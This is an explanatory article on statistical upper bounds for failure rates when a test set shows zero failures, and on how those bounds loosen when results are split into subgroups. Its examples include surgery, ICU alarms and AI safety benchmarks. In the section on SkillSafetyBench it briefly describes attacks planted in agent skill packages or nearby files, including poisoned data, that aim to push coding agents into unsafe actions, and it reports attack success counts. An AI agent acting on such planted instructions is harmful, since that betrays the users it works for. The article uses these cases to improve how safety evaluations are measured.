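# What zero failures in a test set show about its subgroups: sample sizes, error bounds and multiple comparisons

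## What zero failures in n tests say about a failure rate

Before relying on a system, people test it, for example by giving a language model a few hundred dangerous requests or by reviewing a surgical team's first hundred operations. A test (or trial) is one scored attempt that either ends in failure or does not. The failure rate is the probability that a test drawn at random from a stated distribution ends in failure. A test set with no failures is clean, and whoever ran it would like to conclude that the system is safe, often for particular subgroups as well. A subgroup is a part of the test distribution picked out by a property of the input or the user, such as requests in Swahili or patients over eighty.

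Zero failures in n tests give an upper bound on the failure rate, which depends only on n and the chosen confidence level. The true rate may still be above zero. A system that fails once in a thousand tests on average will get through a hundred tests without a failure about 90% of the time. The bound for a subgroup is calculated the same way, with n as the number of tests in that subgroup.

### The exact bound and the rule of three

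Let p be the true failure rate and n the number of tests. One test passes with probability 1 − p, so n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. Take n = 300. A system with a true rate of 0.1% produces a clean set 74% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.5% does so 22% of the time. At 1% the figure is 4.9%, and at 2% it is 0.2%. Somewhere just below 1%, then, a clean set becomes a one-in-twenty accident. That rate is the 95% upper bound. To find it for any n, set the probability of a clean set equal to 0.05 and solve for p:

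(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For a general error level α, the bound is 1 − α^(1/n). Scholz (2007), in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters*, derives the same formula from hypothesis tests. With α = 5%, this method rejects every rate at which the probability of seeing no failures would be 5% or less, and the bound is the upper end of the remaining rates.

The shortcut comes from taking logarithms of both sides of the equation, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is close to 2.996/n, which the rule of three rounds to 3/n. For any other error level α, the numerator is −ln α, which is about 4.6 for a 99% bound.

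| Clean tests (n) | Exact 95% upper bound | 3/n | Excess of 3/n over the exact bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63.2% | 100% | 58% |
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | 16% |
| 30 | 9.50% | 10% | 5.2% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% | 1.6% |
| 300 | 0.994% | 1% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

Both approximations in the derivation push the answer upwards, so 3/n is always slightly too high, which is harmless for a safety claim. In a 2002 letter printed in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies*, Richard Browne complained that the gap is 20% or more below n = 9, 7.8% at n = 20, and still above 2% at n = 80. He proposed 3/(n + 1.7), which stays within about 1% of the exact value from n = 3 upwards. His letter also contains a mistake that is easy to repeat: it gives the exact formula with 0.95 under the root where 0.05 belongs. For 300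 tests without a failure, the wrong version gives 0.017%, which is nearly sixty times too small.

The exact formula is easy to compute, so there is little reason to use an approximation, though the difference is small for large n. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), a paper on detecting machine-written text, calculates that an audit needs 2,995 clean documents to get the bound below 0.1%. The rule of three gives 3,000.

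Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the formula to public test sets for language models. AdvBench has 520 adversarial prompts, so a model with no harmful output on any of them would have an upper bound of 0.57%, about one in 174. With 2,100 clean tests, the size of the largest suite Kaur reviewed, the bound is 0.14%. Whether such a bound is low enough depends on the tolerated rate, the highest failure rate that the claim's user would accept, which must be set before testing. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for checking automated AI evaluators, compares the two on a very small sample. The evaluator raised no false alarms on 20 components, which gives a bound of 13.9%. The protocol confirmed safety because its preset tolerance was 20%, but the same result would have failed at a tolerance of 10%.

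### Where the rule came from

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, credit the rule to a 1981 note by T. A. Louis and to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, whose 1983 article in a medical journal, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, made it widely known. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) applied it to keyhole surgery in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. Keyhole surgery was growing rapidly, and teams were reporting series of operations with no deaths or even no complications. The paper calculated 3/n for published series of keyhole appendix and gallbladder operations, none of which had recorded a major vascular injury leading to death or the loss of a limb. The upper limits ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, which corresponds to a series of only about 25 patients. Eypasch and colleagues called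 it premature or even irresponsible to recommend a technique based on single studies like these.

In 1997 Jovanovic and Levy derived a similar formula, 3/(n + 1), using a Bayesian approach. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) notes that reliability engineers and safety certifiers face the same problem because they monitor large collections of components in which zero failures are common.

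The rule is needed because the textbook method gives no usable interval when there are no failures. The usual standard error of a proportion is the square root of p̂(1 − p̂)/n, where p̂ is the observed rate. With no failures, p̂ is zero, so the standard error is also zero and the interval shrinks to a single point. A zero-width error bar on a perfect score is therefore a sign that the wrong formula was used. Jovanovic and Zalenski pointed out this problem for clinical safety studies in *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997). Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found it on a 20-question benchmark of language models' use of software tools.

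### What the 95% refers to

The 95% confidence level describes the procedure. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains that over many valid applications, 95% intervals contain the true value 95% of the time on average, while any one interval either contains it or does not. Likewise, if someone computes 95% upper bounds throughout a career and all the assumptions hold, on average at most one in twenty of those bounds will fall below the true rate.

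The 95% describes how often the procedure gives a correct bound over repeated test sets, not the probability that the failure rate is below 1% after 300 clean tests. For example, if a laboratory only ever receives systems with a true failure rate of 2%, about one system in 430 will pass all 300 tests, and each time the laboratory will compute an incorrect upper bound of 0.99%. Across all test sets, including those with failures, the bound falls below 2% in under 2% of repetitions, which is within the 5% error rate that a 95% bound allows. Putting a probability on the failure rate itself also requires knowing which rates were plausible before testing, and Bayesian methods include that information.

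The bound also does not predict more clean results, as *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* notes alongside its formula. A system with a true failure rate of 0.3% is well below the bound from 300 clean tests, but it has only a 41% chance of passing another 300 without a failure.

Professionals make these mistakes too. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including researchers, clinicians and statisticians, and found that people often mistook confidence intervals for probability ranges or for predictions of future outcomes. Even someone who writes "95% confident" in a paper may well misunderstand what it means.

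### Why the bound is not an estimate

Winkler and colleagues discuss an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand in which doctors give a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging to 167 patients and see no serious reactions. The established agent causes such reactions in 15 of every 10,000 patients, or 0.15%. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the new agent, twelve times the old agent's rate. The bound is high because only 167 patients received the new agent, and nothing in the data indicates that it is more dangerous. If it were exactly as risky as the old one, there would still be a 78% chance of seeing no serious reactions in 167 patients. Eypasch and colleagues likewise note that a small surgical series has a higher upper limit than a large one, but that this does not mean its patients ran a higher risk.

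Bland notes in *Detecting a single event* that the failure rate that best fits a test set with no failures is zero, though this estimate is uncertain. Some people find zero too strong and calculate the rate as if the next test had failed, which gives 1/(n + 1). Scholz considers this a fairly reasonable estimate but shows that, as an upper bound, it has a confidence level of only about 63%. After 100 tests with no failures, this estimate is 0.99%, while the 95% upper bound is 2.95%.

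Using the bound as though it were the rate can also understate a risk, even though the bound looks cautious. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate puts the chance that she had the disorder at just under 2%. Using an estimate of that rate that Winkler and colleagues built from expert knowledge and the screening record puts it at about 5%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several such bounds in one calculation compounds their pessimism.

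### One-sided and two-sided versions

The bounds so far put the whole 5% error on one side, because the concern is a rate that is too high. A two-sided 95% interval allows 2.5% at each end. Its upper limit solves (1 − p)^n = 0.025, and since ln 0.025 is −3.69, the shortcut becomes 3.7/n. Bland's upper limits of 3.6% for 100 cases without a failure and 0.37% for 1,000 are two-sided. With zero failures the lower limit is zero, so the 2.5% at that end is unused and the upper limit is the same as a one-sided 97.5% bound.

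Bringing the upper limit below 1% takes 299 tests without a failure in the one-sided version and 368 in the two-sided version. (Bland gives 350, at which the two-sided limit rounds to 1%.) Published papers don't always distinguish the two. Eypasch and colleagues call 3/n the upper limit of "the 95% confidence interval", although strictly that term refers to the two-sided interval, whose upper limit is about 3.7/n. Readers can check which version a paper used by multiplying the published limit by n. In a large test set with no failures, a product near 3 means the limit is one-sided, and a product near 3.7 means it is two-sided.

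### When some tests fail

The same reasoning covers a test set with failures in it. Suppose x of the n tests failed. The upper bound is now the rate at which x or fewer failures would have a probability of exactly 5%:

Σ (from i = 0 to x) C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n tests fail. When x = 0, the sum has only one term, (1 − p)^n, which gives the earlier formula. The solution for p is called the Clopper–Pearson bound, after the two statisticians who introduced it in 1934. It equals the 95% quantile of a beta distribution with parameters x + 1 and n − x, which any statistics package or spreadsheet can compute. As a check, Scholz gives an upper bound of 1.21% for 12 failures in 1,600 tests, an observed rate of 0.75%.

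In 300 tests, one failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.99% to 1.57%, and a second raises it to 2.08%. For large n, the bound is about 3/n with no failures, 4.7/n with one and 6.3/n with two.

Statisticians disagree about whether to use this bound. According to *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013), its true coverage never falls below the stated level, and some regulators insist on exact intervals for that reason, but these intervals are wider. Bowyer and colleagues find the Clopper–Pearson interval too conservative and recommend Wilson's approximate interval or a Bayesian one. But their simulations drew the true success rate uniformly between 0 and 1, so few of the simulated systems were near-perfect. When n tests produce no failures, Wilson's one-sided upper bound is about 2.7/n, or 0.89% for 300 tests. A system with a true failure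 rate of 0.9% would pass all 300 tests 6.6% of the time, and the bound would then be too low. Scholz prefers the conservative bound for accidents and other rare, undesirable events, and it seems the better choice for safety claims based on test sets with no failures.

### What the calculation assumes

The tests must be independent, meaning that a failure on one does not change the chance of a failure on another. This is doubtful when many prompts come from one template. The failure rate must be fixed, so the system, its settings and the scoring rule must stay the same throughout. The tests must be drawn at random from a stated distribution, and the bound holds only for that distribution. Kaur shows that, without some assumption linking test prompts to actual use, a clean test result puts no limit on the failure rate in actual use. The scoring must detect every failure, since otherwise the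 bound applies only to the kinds of failure that the scoring detects. The number of tests must be set beforehand, because a tester who decides when to stop by looking at the results needs a sequential procedure instead.

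## How the bound loosens when a test set is split

A claim about one subgroup rests on the tests that fell in that subgroup. If all n_g tests in subgroup g passed, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is roughly 3/n_g. Tests from elsewhere don't enter the formula, because a model can refuse every dangerous request in English and still comply with some in Swahili. (The overall result does carry a little information about each part, and the next section works out how much.)

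Bowyer and colleagues apply the same rule to BIG-Bench, a large benchmark for language models that people often break down into sub-tasks. They argue that results from different sub-tasks do not come from one common distribution, so each sub-task needs its own interval, computed from the number of questions in that sub-task, which is usually much smaller than the benchmark's total.

### Equal parts

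If a system passes all 3,000 tests in a set, the upper bound on its overall failure rate is 0.10%. If the same tests are split into ten equal subgroups, say by language, each subgroup has 300 passed tests and a bound of 0.99%. With a hundred equal subgroups, each has 30 passed tests and a bound of 9.5%. The bounds loosen because each one covers a single subgroup and uses only that subgroup's tests.

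| Equal subgroups (k) | Tests in each | Upper bound for each | Multiple of the overall bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 0.0998% | 1 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.299% | 3.0 |
| 10 | 300 | 0.994% | 10 |
| 30 | 100 | 2.95% | 30 |
| 100 | 30 | 9.50% | 95 |
| 300 | 10 | 25.9% | 259 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 63.2% | 633 |

If n tests are split into k equal parts, each part has n/k tests, so the rule of three gives it a bound of 3/(n/k) = 3k/n, which is k times the overall bound. In this example, the approximation is close up to about a hundred parts. Beyond that, the exact bound is noticeably lower than 3k/n because it cannot exceed 100%.

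A subgroup with a bound of 9.5% could still have a serious problem. Suppose the system fails 5% of the time in one of the hundred subgroups and never in the others. Its overall failure rate is then 0.05%, so the overall claim of "below 0.10%" is true. But there is a 21% chance that the bad subgroup's 30 tests produce no failures, in which case the whole test set has none.

### Unequal and empty subgroups

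Real subgroups are rarely equal in size. A subgroup that makes up a share s_g of the test distribution gets about n × s_g of the n tests, so its bound is about 3/(n × s_g), which is the overall bound divided by s_g. If a language makes up 1% of the distribution, its bound is about 100 times the overall bound.

When testers draw at random instead of filling quotas, the number of tests in each subgroup varies by chance. A subgroup that makes up 1% of the population gets 30 of 3,000 tests on average, but in about 5% of draws it gets fewer than 20 or more than 40. If none fail, the bound is 13.9% with 20 tests and 7.2% with 40. The formula should therefore use the actual count rather than the expected one.

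Rarer subgroups may get no tests at all. A subgroup with a 0.1% share gets three of the 3,000 tests on average and has a 5% chance of getting none. The formula then divides by zero, but the reasoning behind it still works. The bound is the highest failure rate that the data do not reject, and zero tests would produce zero failures at any rate, so the bound is 100%. "No failures observed" is true of an untested subgroup, so a summary that gives failures without test counts makes it look the same as a well-tested one.

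### Crossing attributes

The number of parts grows fastest when people combine attributes. Suppose a tester labels every test with one of five languages, four age groups, three styles of attack and ten hazard categories. This gives 5 × 4 × 3 × 10 = 600 cells, each a combination such as Swahili, over 65, role-play and fraud. If 30,000 tests are spread evenly, each cell gets 50. If all 30,000 pass, the bound is 0.01% overall and 5.8% for a single cell.

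Between those two figures, the bound depends on how many attributes the claim specifies. A claim about one hazard category rests on 3,000 tests and has a bound of 0.10%. Adding the language leaves 600 tests (0.50%), and adding the age group leaves 150 (2.0%). Adding the style of attack leaves the 50 tests of a single cell. A fifth attribute with only two levels would halve each cell to 25 tests and raise the bound to 11.3%.

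Reports often break results down by one attribute at a time, which can hide failures in a combination of attributes. Each cell makes up one sixtieth of its hazard category, so a 5% failure rate in one cell adds only 0.08 percentage points to the category's rate, less than the category's bound of 0.10%. Finding such a cell requires checking the cells individually. Counting every way of fixing some attributes and leaving the others open, four labels of this size define 1,319 subgroups, and computing a bound for each raises the question of correcting for many bounds.

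An even spread is also the favourable case. If testers draw at random and all 600 cells are equally likely, the cell with the fewest tests will typically have about 30, which gives a bound of 9.5%. Unequal shares make the bound looser still for the rarest combinations. For example, if a language has a 2% share, an age group 10%, an attack style 20% and a hazard category 5%, and these attributes are independent, their combination has a share of 0.002%. The expected number of such tests among 30,000 is 0.6, so the cell is more likely than not to be empty.

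### Clean categories in published benchmarks

Benchmarks for language models are often divided this finely already, and cost is one reason their subgroups are small. Bowyer and colleagues mention a contract-reading dataset of 510 documents in 25 contract types, an average of about 20 per type. Law students and experienced attorneys labeled it at an estimated cost of around $2 million, or nearly $4,000 a document. FrontierMath, a benchmark of about 300 research-level mathematics problems, has 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems.

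Safety benchmarks are also divided into categories. *SafetyBench* (Zhang, Lei et al., 2023) has 11,435 multiple-choice questions in seven categories, such as physical health, illegal activities, and privacy and property. A smaller Chinese test set drawn from it has 300 questions per category, 2,100 in all. *Chinese SafetyQA* (2024) divides 2,000 short factual questions into seven primary categories, 27 secondary ones and 103 tertiary ones.

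*SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests agents, which are language models that run commands and edit files. The agents use "skills", packages of instructions and scripts for a particular kind of task. In each case, the user's request is harmless and the attack is in the skill or in files near it. A script written for that case then checks whether the agent did the unsafe thing. The benchmark has 155 cases in six risk domains and 30 categories. To see how much results vary from run to run, Jin and colleagues also ran 60 of the cases, two from each category, three times.

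The table gives the bound for each level of these designs, assuming for illustration that every test passed. For *Chinese SafetyQA* it uses the average category size, so categories smaller than average would have looser bounds.

| Test set | Level | Tests in one subgroup | Upper bound if clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, Chinese subset | Whole | 2,100 | 0.14% |
| | 7 categories | 300 | 0.99% |
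| *Chinese SafetyQA* | Whole | 2,000 | 0.15% |
| | 7 primary categories | about 286 | 1.0% |
| | 27 secondary categories | about 74 | 4.0% |
| | 103 tertiary categories | about 19 | 15% |
| Jin and colleagues, all cases | Whole | 155 | 1.9% |
| | 6 domains | 25–27 | 11% |
| | 30 categories | 4–7 | 35–53% |
| Jin and colleagues, repeated-run subset | Whole | 60 | 4.9% |
| | 6 domains | 10 | 26% |
| | 30 categories | 2 | 78% |

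Kaur asks laboratories to report results separately for each harm category. The Chinese subset's 2,100 questions are divided equally among seven categories, so the bound for each category would be seven times the overall bound. The overall bound applies to an average failure rate that weights the categories equally, regardless of the mix of questions users ask.

None of the models that Zhang and colleagues tested was actually clean. GPT-4, the best of them, answered 96.7% of the physical health questions correctly, which means about ten wrong answers in 300 and an upper bound of 5.6%. On unfairness and bias it got 73.3% right. (A failure here is a wrong answer to a question about safety, which is not the same thing as unsafe behaviour.)

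Both Chinese test sets also contain empty subgroups. Zhang and colleagues removed questions with highly sensitive keywords from the smaller set because the companies' filters would have rejected them. They had already left out a category of sensitive topics because they thought the right answers to political questions might differ between Chinese and English contexts. *Chinese SafetyQA* also excludes political and ideological questions. These exclusions may be sensible for a benchmark, but a perfect score would leave the bound for the excluded questions at 100%.

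### What real clean categories look like

Some categories in the agent results had no successful attacks, but a handful of tests can establish little about a category. The safest combination that Jin and colleagues tested was Claude Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Attacks on it succeeded in 24 of the 155 cases (15.5%), yet 14 of the 30 categories had no successful attack.

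Chance alone would produce about as many clean categories, meaning those with no failures, as the 14 observed, so that number is no reason to think the agent is safer in some categories than in others. If every category had the same true failure rate of 15.5%, a category with four cases would be clean 51% of the time, and one with seven cases 31% of the time. Adding up these probabilities over all 30 categories gives an expected 13 clean ones. Some of the differences between categories may well be real, but four to seven cases are too few to tell.

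One category, in which poisoned training-style data is meant to change the agent's behaviour, had no failures for any of the nine combinations of agent and model. Jin and colleagues conclude that such attacks are much harder to carry out in their current setup. The 45 runs behind this conclusion are better evidence than the results for any single system, but every system ran the same five cases. For any one system, the bound is 45%. Putting all 45 runs into the formula gives 6.4%, but that would bound the average failure rate over the nine systems, and it treats repeated runs of the same five cases as independent tests.

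In their repeated-run study, Jin and colleagues ran 60 cases three times on OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.4 and counted 25, 25 and 29 successful attacks. The count was identical in all three runs for 16 of the 30 categories, and it varied by at most one case for 27 of them. But each category has only two cases, so one case changes its attack success rate by 50 percentage points. Jin and colleagues therefore treat category results as "observed-pattern diagnostics" instead of precise rankings, and report exact counts with their denominators.

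That seems the right way to publish results from such small groups, because a reader can work out the bound of 53% from "0/4" but not from "0%". Results for the domains, with ten cases each, were not very stable either. In the domain that covers leaks and corrupted outputs, attacks succeeded twice in the first run and six times in each of the other two.

### Choosing a formula for small subgroups

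The choice of formula matters little for 3,000 clean tests if the candidates are the exact bound and Wilson's. It matters much more for 30 tests, and some formulas are poor choices at any size. With zero failures, each has a simple form:

- The normal approximation, the textbook method, gives an upper limit of zero.
- Wilson's method also starts from the normal approximation, but calculates the standard error at the rate under consideration instead of the observed rate. With no failures, it solves p = z√(p(1 − p)/n), which gives p = z²/(n + z²). For a one-sided 95% bound, z is 1.645 and z² is about 2.71.
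- The Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues recommend treats all failure rates as equally likely before testing. Its upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/(n + 1)), the exact bound for a test set with one more clean test.
- Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of n independent values between 0 and 1 is likely to fall below its true mean. The resulting bound is √(ln(1/α)/2n).

| Clean tests in the subgroup | Normal | Wilson | Bayesian, uniform prior | Exact | Hoeffding |
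|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 57.5% | 63.2% | 77.6% | 86.5% |
| 10 | 0% | 21.3% | 23.8% | 25.9% | 38.7% |
| 30 | 0% | 8.27% | 9.21% | 9.50% | 22.3% |
| 300 | 0% | 0.894% | 0.990% | 0.994% | 7.07% |
| 3,000 | 0% | 0.0901% | 0.0998% | 0.0998% | 2.23% |

The normal approximation gives an error bar of zero width when there are no failures, and splitting a test set makes this more common. A system with a true failure rate of 1% almost never passes all of 3,000 tests, but it passes all of any given 30 tests 74% of the time. If the 3,000 tests are split into a hundred subgroups of 30, about 74 subgroups would have a zero-width error bar at 0%, which excludes the true rate of 1%.

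Wilson's bound is below the exact one throughout the table, and both the gap and Wilson's error rate grow as subgroups shrink. A system whose true failure rate is just above the Wilson bound passes every test 6.8% of the time with 300 tests, 7.5% with 30, 9.1% with 10 and 18% with two, while a 95% bound allows only 5%. A system whose failure rate equals the exact bound passes every test exactly 5% of the time, so the objection that the exact bound is too conservative is weak when there are zero failures.

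All the bounds in the table are one-sided. Bowyer and colleagues' code produces two-sided intervals. For 30 tests with no failures, the upper limits of those intervals are 11.4% with the Wilson method and 11.6% with the exact method, so a two-sided Wilson limit can be higher than a one-sided exact bound.

Hoeffding's bound errs in the other direction. It is valid but too high when failures are rare, because pass-or-fail results then vary very little, and the bound allows for the largest possible variance, which occurs at a failure rate of 50%. It shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, while the exact bound shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. Splitting 3,000 tests into a hundred parts of 30 therefore multiplies Hoeffding's bound by only ten, but it is 22 times the exact bound at 3,000 tests and still more than twice the exact bound at 30.

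### A case where the formula decided the result

This difference affected a published finding about subgroups. *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (Basu, 2026) studied a way to make AI assistants cheaper. A small classifier sorts each request into an intent, such as checking the calendar or playing music. If the classifier is confident enough, the assistant reuses a stored response. Otherwise, it passes the request to a large language model. A failure is a request that the classifier sorts wrongly but confidently enough to trigger a stored response. Basu looked for confidence thresholds that would keep the failure rate at or below 10%, with 90% statistical confidence.

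Basu tested this on MASSIVE, a dataset of requests to voice assistants. With 549 calibration examples (the examples used to set the threshold) and Hoeffding's bound, the assistant could answer 94% of test requests from storage within the guarantee. An overall guarantee can hide a high error rate for one type of request, or intent, so Basu repeated the calculation for each of the eight intents. It gave a guarantee for only one, checking the calendar, which had 167 calibration examples, and that guarantee covered 60.7% of the intent's requests. The other seven intents had between 32 and 78 examples each.

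Basu attributes their failure to a lack of data and advises collecting about 120 examples per intent. That figure comes from Hoeffding's bound. With no errors, the bound is √(ln 10/2n), which falls below 10% only when n reaches 116, so an intent with 78 examples could not have qualified however good the classifier was. The exact bound with no errors is 1 − 0.1^(1/n) at the same confidence level, and it falls below 10% at 22 examples.

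All seven intents had more than 22 examples. For the smallest, with 32, the exact bound with no errors is 6.9%, against 19% from Hoeffding. An intent with 78 examples could have had four errors and still had a bound below 10%. A strict enough threshold could therefore have given each intent a guarantee. That guarantee might not have been useful, though, because a threshold that lets through no errors may also let through very few requests, depending on the classifier.

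Basu compared the exact bound with other methods on the whole datasets, where it did better than Hoeffding's. On NyayaBench v2, a harder set of assistant requests with 134 calibration examples, it let the assistant answer 18.5% of requests from storage, up from 3.4%. But for individual intents on MASSIVE, Basu mentions only Hoeffding's bound and one based on Bernstein's inequality, which takes the observed variance into account. At zero failures, the Bernstein bound in the form Basu uses is still about four times the exact bound.

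No intent in NyayaBench v2 got its own guarantee either, and in this case there really was too little data. The largest of the 20 intents had 16 calibration examples, and the exact bound for 16 examples with no errors is 13.4%.

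## What the whole test set's result implies for a subgroup

If 3,000 clean tests show that a system fails less than 0.10% of the time overall, it does not follow that it fails less than 0.10% of the time in Swahili. The overall rate is an average, which can be low while one of its parts is high. A change to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), made six days after publication, added a similar warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

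*Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) has a clinical example. Heart monitors in intensive care raise many false alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast rhythm, and the study's model silences the alarms it judges to be false. A failure is a silenced alarm that was genuine, and the tolerated rate was 5% of silenced alarms. In all three training runs the model stayed within 5% overall. But when the monitor had no usable pulse signal, 16 of 213 silenced alarms were genuine (7.5%), compared with 180 of 6,133 (2.9%) when all signals were present. In two of the three runs, the rate in the subgroup without a pulse signal was above 5%. (The counts add up the three runs, which share many of the same alarms.)

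An overall bound implies a looser bound for each subgroup. The study concludes that an overall bound does not imply subgroup bounds, which is right only if it means that the same bound does not apply to them.

### Dividing by the share

Split the test distribution into k subgroups that don't overlap. The overall failure rate is the sum of the subgroup rates, each weighted by its share:

p = s_1 p_1 + s_2 p_2 + … + s_k p_k

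No term is negative, so no single term can be larger than the total. For any subgroup g, then, s_g p_g ≤ p, and dividing by the share gives

p_g ≤ p / s_g

If p is at most 0.0998%, then p_g is at most 0.0998% divided by s_g. The table compares this bound with the one from the subgroup's own tests, assuming the subgroup gets exactly its expected number of the 3,000 tests.

| Share of the subgroup | Average number of tests | Overall bound ÷ share | Bound from its own tests |
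|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,500 | 0.200% | 0.200% |
| 10% | 300 | 0.998% | 0.994% |
| 1% | 30 | 9.98% | 9.50% |
| 0.2% | 6 | 49.9% | 39.3% |
| 0.1% | 3 | 99.8% | 63.2% |

The two bounds are nearly equal for all but the rarest subgroups. Dividing by the subgroup's share gives the higher figure because it allows for the chance that a random draw puts fewer tests than average in the subgroup. The rarest subgroups may get no tests, so even a subgroup that always fails could go unnoticed.

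In a particular sample, the division can instead give the lower bound. If only 20 tests happen to fall in a subgroup with a 1% share, the subgroup's own tests give a bound of 13.9%, while the division still gives 9.98%. The tester should decide beforehand which bound to report, because always taking the lower of two 95% bounds guarantees only 90% confidence.

In the alarm study, the division gives no useful limit for the subgroup. Alarms without a pulse signal were at most 3.4% of the silenced ones, and 5% divided by 3.4% is more than 100%. Every silenced alarm in that subgroup could have been genuine without putting the overall rate above 5%.

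### One event covers every subgroup

The overall bound is too low in at most 5% of repetitions. Whenever it is correct, the division gives a correct bound for every subgroup, because all of them are calculated from the same p. Even with a thousand such bounds, there is at least a 95% probability that all of them are correct, so they need no correction for multiple comparisons. Bounds from separately sampled subgroups may need one because they can be wrong independently of one another.

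In the earlier example of 30,000 clean tests in 600 equally likely cells, the single clean result bounds the failure rates of all 1,319 subgroups at once. These bounds are close to those from each subgroup's own tests, even for a single cell, where the bound is 6.0%. The subgroups can overlap, and nobody has to list them in advance.

The test cases don't need subgroup labels either. Suppose a hospital knows from its admissions records that 4% of its patients are over ninety. It draws 3,000 cases at random, without recording ages, and finds no failures. The failure rate for patients over ninety is then at most 2.5%.

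The subgroup rates also limit one another, because their weighted sum cannot exceed the overall rate. If the 3,000 tests cover a hundred equal subgroups, any one could have a failure rate of nearly 10%, but at most four could have a rate above 2%.

### Why the bound cannot be lower

Even if a system passes every test, all of its failures could lie in one subgroup. In that case p_g = p/s_g, so any smaller upper bound on p_g would be wrong for some systems. Suppose a system fails 10% of the time in a subgroup that makes up 1% of cases and never fails elsewhere. Its overall failure rate is 0.1%, and it would pass all of 3,000 random tests with probability 0.999^3000, or about 5%.

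A tighter upper bound on a subgroup's failure rate requires an assumption about how unevenly failures can be spread. If we could justify assuming that no subgroup fails at more than five times the average rate, every subgroup would have an upper bound of 0.50%, however small its share. Finding no failures in the test set is not evidence for such an assumption.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, proved a similar limit for prediction intervals, such as a doctor's statement that a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure by 10 to 15 mmHg. Such statements could be right for 95% of patients on average and still be wrong for every patient under 25. One way to make them right at least 95% of the time in every subgroup with a share of 10% or more is to use intervals that miss only 0.5% of the time overall. By the same division,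 these intervals miss at most 5% of the time in any such subgroup.

But intervals that rarely miss have to be very wide. The paper's main theorem shows that, when patients' characteristics vary continuously, no method that is valid for every possible distribution can make them substantially narrower. Narrower intervals are possible if the requirement covers only a restricted family of subgroups, such as age bands fixed in advance, and those subgroups have enough data.

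For failure rates, the equivalent is to name a subgroup in advance and use only its own tests. The table shows that this tightens the subgroup's bound only slightly when the whole test set has no failures, but it helps much more when there are failures elsewhere. Suppose five of the 3,000 tests fail, none of them in a subgroup with a 10% share. The overall bound rises to 0.35%, and dividing it by the share gives a subgroup bound of 3.5%. The subgroup's own 300 tests, with no failures, still give 0.99%.

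### Random draws and true shares

The division is valid only if the tests are random draws from the distribution the claim is about, and s_g is the subgroup's true share of that distribution. Estimating the share from the test set itself is risky when someone picks the subgroup afterwards. If a hundred subgroups each have a 1% share, then in a random draw of 3,000 tests, the subgroup with the most tests will typically have about 44, which gives an estimated share of 1.5% and a bound of 6.8% instead of the correct 10.0%.

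A separate usage log is a better source, but the shares it gives are uncertain too. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) estimates the reliability of language-model agents that read hazard statements for chemicals. If m of M logged requests belong to a subgroup, its formula puts the subgroup's expected share between m/(M + c) and (m + c)/(M + c), where c is the weight given to prior opinion. With 10 requests out of 1,000 and c = 2, the interval runs from 1.0% to 1.2%. This range reflects different possible prior opinions but leaves out sampling error in the log, so its lower end is not a safe number to divide by.

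A more cautious calculation uses a 97.5% lower bound of 0.48% for the subgroup's share and, after 3,000 clean tests, a 97.5% upper bound of 0.123% for the overall failure rate. Both bounds hold at least 95% of the time, and dividing the second by the first gives an upper bound of 26% for the subgroup's failure rate. The bound was 10% when the share was known to be exactly 1%.

Balanced test sets cause a different problem. For *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, three suppliers wrote prompts to order for 12 hazard categories, and the official set has 1,000 prompts in each. If a model passed all 12,000, the upper bound on its failure rate for an even mix of the categories would be 0.025%, and dividing by one twelfth would give 0.30% for each category.

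Suppose that half of all hazardous requests from real users are about nonviolent crimes. Dividing 0.025% by 50% gives a bound of 0.05% for that category, a sixth of the 0.30% that its 1,000 tests can support. The calculation is wrong because the 0.025% applies to the test set's mix of prompts, while the 50% is a share of real users' requests. Even the correct 0.30% applies only to prompts like the ones the suppliers wrote.

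Other test sets are hard on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) includes a benchmark built around conversations that earlier models handled badly, and warns that the benchmark's error rates do not represent average traffic. On the harassment prompts in this benchmark, 17.8% of GPT-5.5's outputs were unsafe. OpenAI also ran the model on a broadly representative sample of recent conversations, and estimated that about 0.056% of all conversation turns might violate its harassment policy.

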